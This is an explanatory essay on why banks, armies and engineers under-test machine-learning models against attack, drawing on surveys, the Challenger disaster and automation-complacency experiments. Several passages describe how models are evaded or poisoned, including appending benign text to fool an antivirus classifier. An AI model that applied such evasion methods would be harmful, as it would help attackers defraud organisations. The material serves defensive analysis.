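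Outsiders learn even less than insiders do when no attacks are reported. If a bank would notice 90% of attacks but disclose only 10% of those, an outsider would hear of 9%. A bank that has noticed no attack can reasonably lower its estimate of the chance that it was attacked to about 2%, while an outsider who has heard of none should still put that chance at about 18%. A second bank would therefore be wrong to be reassured because the first has reported no attacks.

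Repeated attacks are easier to notice if staff have an independent chance of noticing each one. If that chance is 10% and an attacker tries 20 times, staff have an 88% chance of noticing at least one attempt, and having no reports lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 20% to about 3%. But if the attacker uses the same trick every time, staff who miss it once will probably keep missing it, so 20 attempts may be hardly easier to notice than one.

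The bank cannot learn its chance of noticing an attack from the attacks it has missed, but it could stage attacks and count how many its staff catch. Without such a test, engineers may well overestimate that chance. About half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents rated an attack in the next 12 months as unlikely or very unlikely. Organisations had more defences in place if their respondents had seen circumventions or expected attacks. This fits with engineers defending less when they have seen no attacks, but having more defences may also help an organisation notice more attacks.

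### The case against robust models

An organisation that faces few attacks may still have good reason to spend little on making its models robust, meaning hard for an attacker to subvert. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should concentrate on accuracy and worry less about robustness. A robust model can need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. It is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it ignores weak patterns that help with prediction but could be exploited by an attacker.

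They compare the costs of the two kinds of model. In their equation, every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets hostile inputs wrong only as often as normal ones. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are hostile, and r the cost of an error on a hostile input divided by the cost of an error on a normal one. Leaving out the cost of training, and rearranging their equation, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

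z = q × r × A / (1 − q + q × r)

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are hostile, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, so r is 1. The largest acceptable loss of accuracy, z, is then 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. If attacks are rarer, the acceptable loss is smaller.

The result changes greatly when hostile errors cost more. In the earlier invented example, a bank's model was 99.5% accurate on normal transactions, and 0.01% of transactions were hostile. If both kinds of error cost the same, the bank should accept a loss of accuracy of only 0.01 percentage points. But a hostile error in that example cost 250 times as much as a normal one, and with r at 250 the bank could accept a loss of 2.4 points. That limit may be too high, since it would allow about 24,000 extra errors in a million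 transactions, and a bank that blocked so many honest customers would probably lose some of them. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a borrower whom the bank approved by mistake may still repay, while a criminal may have moved the money abroad.

Raff and colleagues also argue that many attacks are impractical. An attacker who knows everything about a model and its data usually has an easier way to do damage, such as altering a patient's medical record instead of fooling the model that reads the scan. When attackers had only partial knowledge, their attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests. Raff and colleagues consider evasion realistic for attackers with limited knowledge, but poisoning an unrealistic threat for most companies. These ratings rest partly on their judgement, and the sabotaged labels reported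 in Grosse and colleagues' survey suggest that poisoning needs less skill than they assume.

Raff and colleagues then examined eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from ATLAS. Several were academic demonstrations, or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company. In another, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues proposed changing the identity check, for example by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, which would not require a more robust model.

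They suggest similar measures for other systems. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label so that later tampering can be detected. It can also restrict who may use a model, add rules written by people, and retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend thoroughly checking randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone is worried about attacks.

### A bank facing organised fraud

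The claim that attacks are rare is much weaker for banks. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Raff and colleagues write that financial institutions face a continuous threat of attack because the potential reward is so high.

Attacks also seem rarer when the definition of an attack is narrower. Raff and colleagues left out ATLAS cases in which people had fooled a model without using software to find its weaknesses. That rule would also exclude a fraudster who tries different amounts by hand until a payment goes through, although the bank loses the same money as it would if the fraudster had used software.

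Their advice about other defences is more convincing. A bank can limit payments from new accounts or confirm unusual ones by phone, and both measures may work even when a criminal has evaded the model. A robust model would do little against fraudsters who persuade customers to make the payments themselves.

By the rule of three, a bank would need about 30,000 random checks that find no attack to put an upper bound of 0.01% on the share of hostile transactions. In the invented example, even that share cost the bank about $400,000 per million transactions. A bank can reasonably decide against a robust model, but it should therefore base that decision on tests of its other defences rather than on a lack of reports.

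### An army facing a state

Raff and colleagues make the same exception for governments, whose adversaries include states with enough resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Armies used camouflage and decoys long before machine learning existed, so an army that uses a model to find rocket launchers should expect the enemy to try to fool the model. A lack of reported attacks would barely lower such a high initial estimate of the risk. It is even weaker evidence in peacetime, because a state that has found a weakness may save it for a war so that the other side has no chance to fix it.

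Some of the alternative defences are also unavailable. The army can sign its training data and retrain its model often, but it cannot require enemy drivers to register before a drone photographs their vehicles. The enemy may also capture a drone and study the model inside it. Raff and colleagues consider robust models especially useful when an attacker can do this. Their example is antivirus software from the company Cylance. Because anyone could obtain the product, researchers worked out which pieces of text made it treat a file as safe and added them to malicious files.

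Accuracy on ordinary inputs matters more here too, because an error on one could lead to a strike on a water truck. In the earlier example, the model wrongly marked about 100 of 10,000 vehicles as launchers. If a robust version did so twice as often, officers would have about 200 mistakes to catch. The army therefore needs to test both versions against decoys and camouflage as well as ordinary traffic, and count false targets separately from missed launchers. It also needs other ways to find launchers, because even a perfectly robust model cannot recognise one hidden in a barn.

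## How does apparent safety weaken engineering practice?

A bank that judges its defences by testing them depends on engineers to run the tests, but interviews and surveys since 2020 show that many engineers hardly test their models against attack. Apparent safety may be the reason, but this is hard to establish because the same engineers often lacked knowledge, tools and time.

### What engineers leave undone

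Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Only one participant had tested a model against attack before release, and none monitored models in use for attacks.

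Most of them did test their models in other ways. One promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model, and others tried negative numbers or very large ones. These tests find accidental failures, but they could miss an evasion attack that uses an ordinary-looking payment. Another participant compared the current data with last month's. That could reveal heavy poisoning, but one well-disguised fraudulent payment would hardly change the monthly statistics.

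In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in 28 organisations, including two banks and four government bodies. They spoke to a developer and a person responsible for security at each. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried mostly about fraudulent emails and malware.

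Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021), in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, asked teams which of 14 recommended practices they followed. In the 42 complete responses, security was the least followed practice, and few teams carried out risk assessments or had outsiders audit their systems.

Some people felt safe because they thought someone else had taken care of security. Many of the security analysts in the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed that TensorFlow, PyTorch and other popular libraries for building models were secure against attack because large companies had published them. A bank data scientist interviewed by Mink and colleagues was "not that concerned" because the security team would be the first line of defence, but also said that the two teams had never worked on a project together. The bank's clients could query its models,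 so a dishonest client might have extracted private data from the answers without breaking into its systems.

### From no known attack to less concern

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to showing that a lack of attacks makes engineers less vigilant. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker could strike. One participant's company let the public upload images. The participant recognised that this could be used to poison the training data, but the company had not seen much of it, so it was "not really a concern".

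Seven of the 15 participants doubted that anyone had the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked on medical applications, could not see what an attacker would gain from fooling the model. Nine believed that something they already did would work as a defence. Some of these measures, such as having people check outputs, do make an attack harder, but most participants who used human checks had introduced them for other reasons.

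The low concern may have been justified. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that harmful attacks could still have been rare, and an image-recognition start-up may have had little to fear. However, one participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen "plenty of cases" in which ordinary criminals exploited gaps in AI systems or the processes around them.

A defence data scientist interviewed by Mink and colleagues saw attacks "all the time", and was the only one of the 21 participants who could recall being assigned a task that explicitly covered them. Yet clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to persuade its data suppliers that the attacks were real.

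Working in defence did not by itself have this effect. Another participant, who had worked on radar for a defence contractor, considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields. A third, who classified aerial images using government data, said that neither they nor their colleagues had come across research on attacks. Seeing attacks may matter more than working in a particular sector. But the participant who saw them all the time was also the only one with colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning, so it is impossible to tell from three interviews whether the experience or the expertise made the difference.

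### The feedback loop

If engineers do lower their guard because a model seems safe, the effect can feed on itself. In a bank, it would work like this:

1. The fraud model is accurate on the payments that staff have checked, and nobody has noticed an attack. Engineers and managers conclude that the risk is low.
2. The bank pays for fewer days of testing and stores fewer of the model's scores.
3. Engineers find fewer weaknesses, and staff notice fewer attacks.
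4. The lower numbers seem to confirm that the risk is low, so the bank cuts the next budget too.

How fast the budget shrinks depends on how managers set it. Let B be this year's days of testing, y the number of weaknesses engineers find per day, and k the days of testing that managers fund next year for each weakness found this year. Next year's budget is then

B_next = k × y × B

If k × y is below 1, the testing budget shrinks every year. Suppose managers fund 5 days of testing for each weakness found, and engineers find 15 weaknesses in 100 days. Then k × y is 0.75, and testing falls from 100 days to 75, 56 and 42 over the next three years. The number of weaknesses found each year falls from 15 to about 6, a drop of 58%. Managers may think the model has become safer, although engineers still find just as many weaknesses per day of testing.

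They could avoid this mistake by looking at the number of weaknesses found per day of testing (y), which stays at 0.15 throughout. The cuts might also stop by themselves. Engineers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, so a shorter round of tests may find more per day. If y rose to 0.2, k × y would equal 1 and the budget would stop shrinking.

The evidence for each link in the loop varies greatly.

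| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No known attack leads to less concern | One explicit statement to Bieringer and colleagues; half of their participants doubted attackers' motives or abilities | Supported by a few interviews |
| High accuracy leads to less concern about attacks | No direct test in these studies | Inferred |
| Less concern leads to less testing and logging | Low priority for defences in the interviews by Mink and colleagues; more defences where Grosse and colleagues' respondents expected attacks | Supported by association; cause unclear |
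| Less testing leads to fewer known problems | Engineers cannot record a weakness that nobody looks for or notices | Close to true by definition |
| Fewer known problems lead to more confidence | Experiments on other kinds of risk | Inferred for machine-learning engineers |

Some evidence from finance suggests that accuracy does not always lead to trust. Karaosman and colleagues found that accuracy alone had not persuaded financial institutions to rely on AI for information about attackers. Eight of their 14 survey respondents used it infrequently because they wanted clearer explanations and more assurance. Yet the institutions they studied did little to monitor their models, test them against attack or document them in a form auditors could use. An institution that is cautious about adopting a model may therefore still fail to secure it carefully.

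### Learning too much from success

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the classic account of how repeated success can weaken engineering standards. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found heat damage on rings from several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time they analysed the damage and concluded that enough safety margin remained, and the next shuttle returned safely. They came to expect damage that should have made them doubt the design.

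Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what its own standards once ruled out, because nothing terrible has followed. In her account, the people involved mostly followed their organisation's procedures and believed they were acting responsibly. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate was still about 12%.

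A fraud team could relax its standards in the same way. Suppose its rules forbid releasing a model that fails a test against manipulated payments, but the team makes an exception to meet a deadline and no losses follow. After several more exceptions, nobody treats a failed test as a reason to hold back a model. Normalisation of deviance might explain why a bank abandons a test, but it can't explain why a bank never introduced one, and most of the engineers interviewed by Mink and colleagues had never had a standard for attacks.

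Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a problem that by luck did no harm. Participants' ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the failed one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, even though the stated chance of damage was the same.

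A bank could make the same mistake if it found a fraudster's test payments by accident, before any large theft, and counted the discovery as a success for its defences. In later experiments, however, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when it looked like one they had escaped.

Organisations often respond to attacks that cost them nothing. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, yet 61% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack took some action to prevent another. Most of these attacks were fraudulent emails, which are easier to recognise than an attack on a model.

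People may underestimate a rare danger because they have not experienced it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) asked participants to choose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, the risky option paid $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, and the other always paid $3. Among participants who read these odds, 36% chose the risky option, compared with 88% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons to sample the outcomes. This second group acted as if getting nothing were less likely than it was.

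One reason is that small samples often miss rare events. Participants typically drew about seven times from each option. With seven draws, 21% of people would never see an event that had a 20% chance of occurring on each draw, and 48% would never see one that had a 10% chance. Similarly, if a bank has a 10% chance each year of noticing an attack on its model, an engineer who has worked there for three years has a 73% chance of never having seen one. Participants also gave more weight to their later draws, which suggests that even an engineer who has seen an attack may discount it after a few years without another.

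Engineers can also read about attacks, and people who read the odds of a rare event often give it too much weight. But many engineers have neither direct experience of attacks nor information about their odds. Several engineers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew about attacks on models only from podcasts, blogs or social media, and had usually come across them by chance.

### Ignorance, missing tools and weak incentives

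Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not known that models could be attacked in these ways. None of the 21 participants had met the subject in an online course, and only three had studied it at university. Engineers who have never heard of evasion attacks cannot have concluded from a year without incidents that such attacks are rare, so ignorance explains their missing tests better than complacency does.

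Partial knowledge can also leave a model open to attack. One participant knew about evasion but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. But the company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, so an attacker could have searched for a successful input without breaking in. The participant's concern was low because of this technical mistake, and a longer record without attacks would not have changed that concern.

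Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This fits the ignorance explanation, but the sample was only 12 people. Neither security result would remain significant after the usual correction for six tests, and experience of machine-learning work narrowly missed significance even without it (p = 0.056, against 0.035 for experience in security).

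Tools can help even experienced staff. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners compared three methods of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Two of the methods scored relatively well for revealing security issues that participants would otherwise have overlooked. One participant called a type of attack that hides instructions in a system's input "a real eye-opener". This person was apparently willing to consider attacks but had not known where to look.

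However, a lack of tools is hard to separate from a lack of knowledge. When 22 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they lacked the right tools, free software for testing models against attack already existed. Many of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would look for a ready-made package, but none knew of one. Even an engineer who found the research might have had good reason to hesitate, because researchers had broken all the proposed defences against evasion, as Serban and colleagues point out.

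Engineers also had little incentive to look. Mink and colleagues heard about projects with no time for defences, expert teams that would cost millions of dollars a year, and a bank that would not accept lower accuracy because it did not want to lose money. Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Engineers passed the job to security staff, web developers or the company's owner, whether or not they knew anything about attacks on models. Serban and colleagues found that teams were more likely to explain decisions to users than to secure their models, and suggest that this was partly because laws on explanation were more mature.

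Weak incentives may themselves result from apparent safety. An engineer who skips a test because the schedule leaves no room for it is not complacent. But the manager who set the schedule may have left the test out because the model had never caused trouble, and the client may not have asked for it because no attack had made the news. Researchers who interviewed only engineers would attribute the skipped test to a lack of time. They would also need to ask the people who set budgets what evidence they used, to find out whether complacency began there.

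### What has changed since

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported having a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 40% reviewed their tools periodically, while 24% assessed them once. Over the same period, 87% of respondents named AI-related weaknesses as the fastest-growing cyber risk.

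This rise makes it harder to argue that organisations are stuck in the loop. The complacency explanation would also predict such a rise when a threat becomes more visible, although new rules or cheaper tools could also have caused it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that AI adoption is still outpacing readiness to secure it, but it relies partly on the 2025 figure of 37%, which the newer survey has superseded.

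The 64% figure may also overstate how much testing takes place. AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* reports a sample of 804 executives, academics and leaders from civil society and public-sector cybersecurity, who may know little about what engineers do each day. A "process" could be just a supplier questionnaire. Interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) included a complaint that firms could not assure clients of an AI system's security because they had no assurance from the vendor. They also included an account of customers taking more interest in security while the supplier's model and security systems stayed the same.

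British businesses reported much less preparation. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% told DSIT and the Home Office that they had security practices for its risks. This figure is not directly comparable with the 64%, since it covers businesses of all sizes and includes some that had not yet adopted AI. The same research found that well-publicised cyber attacks had made organisations take the risk more seriously, but the share of businesses training their staff stayed at 19%. Greater concern does not automatically improve practice, so something other than a lack of concern may be keeping it poor.

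### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the interview studies describes engineers at one point in time. Complacency develops over time, so a researcher would need to follow the same teams for several years and record their testing hours, training, tools and any known attacks. If complacency is the cause of weak testing, testing should fall as time passes after a known attack and rise after a new one, even when staff and tools stay the same. If ignorance is the cause, testing should be low from the first release and rise after training. If the cause is missing tools, testing should jump when a popular library adds a ready-made test, and if it is weak incentives, testing should change with deadlines, audits or customers' demands.

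The British survey's yearly averages are too coarse to show whether the firms that cut back on precautions were the ones that had noticed fewer attacks. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% in 2024/2025 and stayed there the following year. The share of small businesses carrying out risk assessments then fell from 48% to 41% in that second year, as we would expect if firms were growing complacent. But the firms with the fewest employees tightened several controls over the same period.

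An experiment could test the mechanism more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred engineers to divide a budget for a fraud model between improving its accuracy, testing it against attack and logging its decisions. All the engineers would read the same description of the model, except that some would read that it was 95% accurate and others 99.5%. Half would also read that staff had noticed no attacks in two years, while the rest would read nothing about past attacks. Half of each group would receive an hour's training on how attackers fool models before dividing the budget.

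All the engineers would also need to know that the bank could not detect an attack. The two quiet years would then not be evidence about the risk, and spending less on testing because of them would be a mistake. If trained engineers still spent less because of the quiet years, ignorance of attacks could not be the reason. If training raised spending and the quiet years made no difference, complacency would be a much weaker explanation for engineers' behaviour, and the bank would do better to teach them about attacks than to warn them against overconfidence.

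## Why do people check a reliable system less?

Psychologists have tested complacency much more directly in operators than in engineers. Since the early 1990s, they have had people supervise simulated automation that sometimes fails, and counted how many failures people catch. The experimenters plan every failure, so their figures include the ones people miss, unlike a bank's records, which omit errors nobody has discovered.

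### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at the right level, while software monitored four gauges. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the software usually switched on a red light and corrected the fault. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

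Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for six participants, and 9 (56.25%) in every block for another six. For the remaining 12 participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the constant and alternating groups had the same number of faults that the software missed and they had to catch themselves.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes an experiment in which participants caught 82% of the software's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. The researchers who ran the experiment had predicted it from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly see something in the same form stop questioning their first impression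 of it.

When the software's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how closely people checked it, which the researchers had not expected. People whose software missed nearly half the faults seemed to neglect checking about as much as people whose software missed an eighth of them. This counts against the claim that a low error rate breeds complacency, because steadiness seems to have mattered more than accuracy. But with only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

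Inattention could cancel out the benefit of better software. If software consistently corrects 87.5% of faults and a person catches a third of the rest, together they deal with about 92% of all faults. The software whose reliability varied corrected only 72% on average, but with a person who caught 82% of the rest, the total would be about 95%.

In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped correcting faults altogether. Participants who were used to constant reliability then caught more faults, but still fewer than the others. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied.

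### Very rare failures

Even the better software in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than most operators would tolerate. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail once in half an hour. People who also had to track the target and manage fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing gauge faults without automation. More of them caught it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

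People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well early and late. However, people with a much simpler watching task and no other task to distract them also got worse over time, so boredom or fatigue may explain part of the decline.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, provide better evidence on the effect of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched several displays for failures, including a single automation failure across three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also declined with experience and was worse on more demanding displays. Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. This fits a 1992 suggestion by Parasuraman and colleagues that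 complacency could also limit performance when automation was 99% to 100% reliable. Reliability may affect monitoring little between 56% and 87.5%, where failures are frequent anyway, and much more above that.

### Attention goes to other tasks

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias mainly to how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one a machine is handling to those they must do themselves. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person learns that neglect is safe and attends to the machine's task even less, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Noticing a failure can reverse the process. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

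Reports from working pilots and controllers also suggest that people monitor less when another task takes their attention. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from a confidential American reporting scheme. People lost track of what was happening mainly because they had failed to monitor something, most often because another task distracted them. Jones and Endsley counted this distraction separately from over-reliance on automation. In a 1972 accident near Miami, for example, an airline crew busy with a landing-gear light did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

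But people who watch the gauges less do not necessarily do better at their other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people using automation with constant reliability were no better at tracking or fuel management than people using automation with varying reliability. The constant-reliability group may have given these tasks more attention with little effect, or their minds may have wandered.

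Putting the automated task in front of people is also not enough to make them monitor it well. In a later experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), the gauges were in the centre of the screen, and the six people whose automation had constant reliability still monitored them poorly. A bank that moves the model's score to the middle of an analyst's screen should therefore not assume that the analyst will think about the score.

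### Expectation raises the bar

People can also look straight at a fault and miss it because they do not expect one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, people typically gave up on an empty image in less time than they needed to find a tool. No machine was helping them, so trust in automation cannot explain the result.

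Part of this adjustment may be sensible. Suppose a fraud analyst wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a chance p of each output being wrong. By signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions from uncertain evidence, the analyst should report an error only if the evidence is more than

(1 − p) / p

times as likely to appear with an error as without one. If half the outputs are wrong, this bar is 1, so slightly suspicious evidence is enough. If one output in a hundred is wrong, the bar is 99. But the calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally harmful. If missing an error does 99 times as much harm, the bar drops back to 1, and an analyst who waits for overwhelming evidence is making a serious mistake.

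Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suggested that people miss rare items because they answer "no" so often that they get into a rhythm and press the wrong key. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect nearly disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used more realistic images of luggage and found that letting people correct mistakes did not remove the effect. Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) later found a large effect in data from a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

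Rare errors are harder to catch, but fewer errors usually get through when the model is more accurate. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, a person reviewing 10,000 outputs would miss 160 of 1,000 errors if one output in ten were wrong, and 30 of 100 if one in a hundred were wrong. A bank would be wrong to assume that its analysts still catch 84% of errors after the model improves.

### Trust and habit

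Trust, unlike expectation, concerns the machine as a whole, and it may lead an analyst not to open the account history at all. It tends to grow with each success. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to cover the same two studies as the 2007 paper. Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall. This is an association, so some other trait could explain both. Bailey and Scerbo varied reliability experimentally, which affected both trust and monitoring, but this does not show that trust caused the poorer monitoring.

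Studies conflict on how scores on a complacency questionnaire relate to performance. High scorers did better in the experiment that Lee and See cite. Gawron describes a later NASA study by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students took the same questionnaire, but the high scorers did worse and were more prone to boredom.

People do not always stop using a machine soon after it fails, which suggests that trust alone does not determine use. Victor Riley tested this with a simple computer task in which students could let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% of them used the automation under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, but the share did not fall after the automation had failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period in which it was failing. Many of the students were thus reluctant to start using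 the automation, and those who did seemed reluctant to stop. Their use looks more like habit than a response to a running estimate of the automation's accuracy.

### Skill fades

People who rarely do a task by hand may lose the ability to tell when a machine has done it badly. Kaber and Endsley list this loss of skill among the drawbacks of supervising automation from a distance, along with slower detection of changes and a poorer understanding of the situation.

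Skill does not fade within minutes. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to software for ten, and then take it back. After four cycles, the researchers found no lasting drop in performance.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who said their thoughts wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Fraud analysts mostly do thinking tasks, so they may be losing the kind of skill that fades more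 easily.

The damage also depends on how much of the job the machine does. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of a job, people performed better and had less work while it was functioning, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when it failed. These problems were most likely once automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action.

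In the targeting example, a map layer that marks clinics supports the officer's own analysis, while a ranked list of targets also automates part of the decision. A wrong entry on the list might therefore harm an army more than a wrong mark on the map, even if both systems were equally accurate. The experiments reported average performance and did not measure either system, so an army would have to test its own officers to find out whether this is true.

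### When checking less is rational

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a fault does not prove someone was complacent. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything. The best plan may be to check a reliable gauge only occasionally, and in that case even an ideal observer would miss a fault that appears and disappears between checks. To call someone complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would check the gauge and show that the person checked it less often.

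The objection applies well to the 1992 report. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants that the software was not completely reliable and needed supervision, but also told them to focus on tracking and fuel. Any fault that went unnoticed corrected itself after ten seconds, so neglecting the gauges did little harm inside the simulation. Participants may have done roughly what a sensible person would do with those instructions.

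*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for how people should divide their attention by assigning a penalty to each way of doing so. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a pattern with a higher penalty, which suggests complacency. But their pattern became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so. Both findings depend on the penalties the researchers chose for a glance and a missed fault.

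Outside the laboratory, an organisation can estimate those costs in money. Let p be the believed chance that an output is wrong, s the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

p × s × L > c

Suppose a bank's model approves large business transfers. Each wrong approval loses the bank $50,000, a check catches 80% of wrong approvals, and each check costs $25 in staff time. If the bank believes one approval in 1,000 is wrong, it expects a check to save 0.001 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $40, on average. That is more than the check costs, so the bank should check every approval.

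The bank should update its belief about the error rate as results come in. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent this belief. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Each confirmed error adds 1 to a, and each approval confirmed as correct adds 1 to b. The bank starts with Beta(1, 999), with an average of 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 error-free cases, the belief is Beta(1, 1999), with an average of 1 in 2,000. A check is then worth only $20, so the bank stops checking.

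| Error-free cases | Believed chance of an error | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $40 |
| 600 | 1 in 1,600 | $25 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 4,000 | $10 |

A bank that recalculated after every case would stop checking sooner, after 600 cases. If its own checks are its only source of results, it should stop a little later, because the checks miss a fifth of the errors. In that case, 1,000 checks that find no errors lower the bank's estimate of the chance of an error to about 1 in 1,800, and a check is worth about $22, which is still less than it costs.

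If the error rate is stable and the bank's first estimate was reasonable, it is not over-trust to stop checking. The bank will still lose money on an occasional wrong approval, and an investigator who looks only at that approval may blame an analyst for not checking it. Moray and Inagaki argue that the investigator also has to count the cost of all the checks that would have found nothing.

However, skipping a check may be rational for an analyst but not for the bank. If an analyst bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed error, for example through a bad performance appraisal, a check worth $40 to the bank is worth $4 to the analyst. A strict quota may also make each check a greater burden to the analyst than to the bank. Fading skill reduces the value of checking too. If analysts become half as good at spotting errors, so that s falls to 0.4, the same check is worth only $20 to the bank,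 and checking is no longer worthwhile under the rule, even though nobody's opinion of the model has changed.

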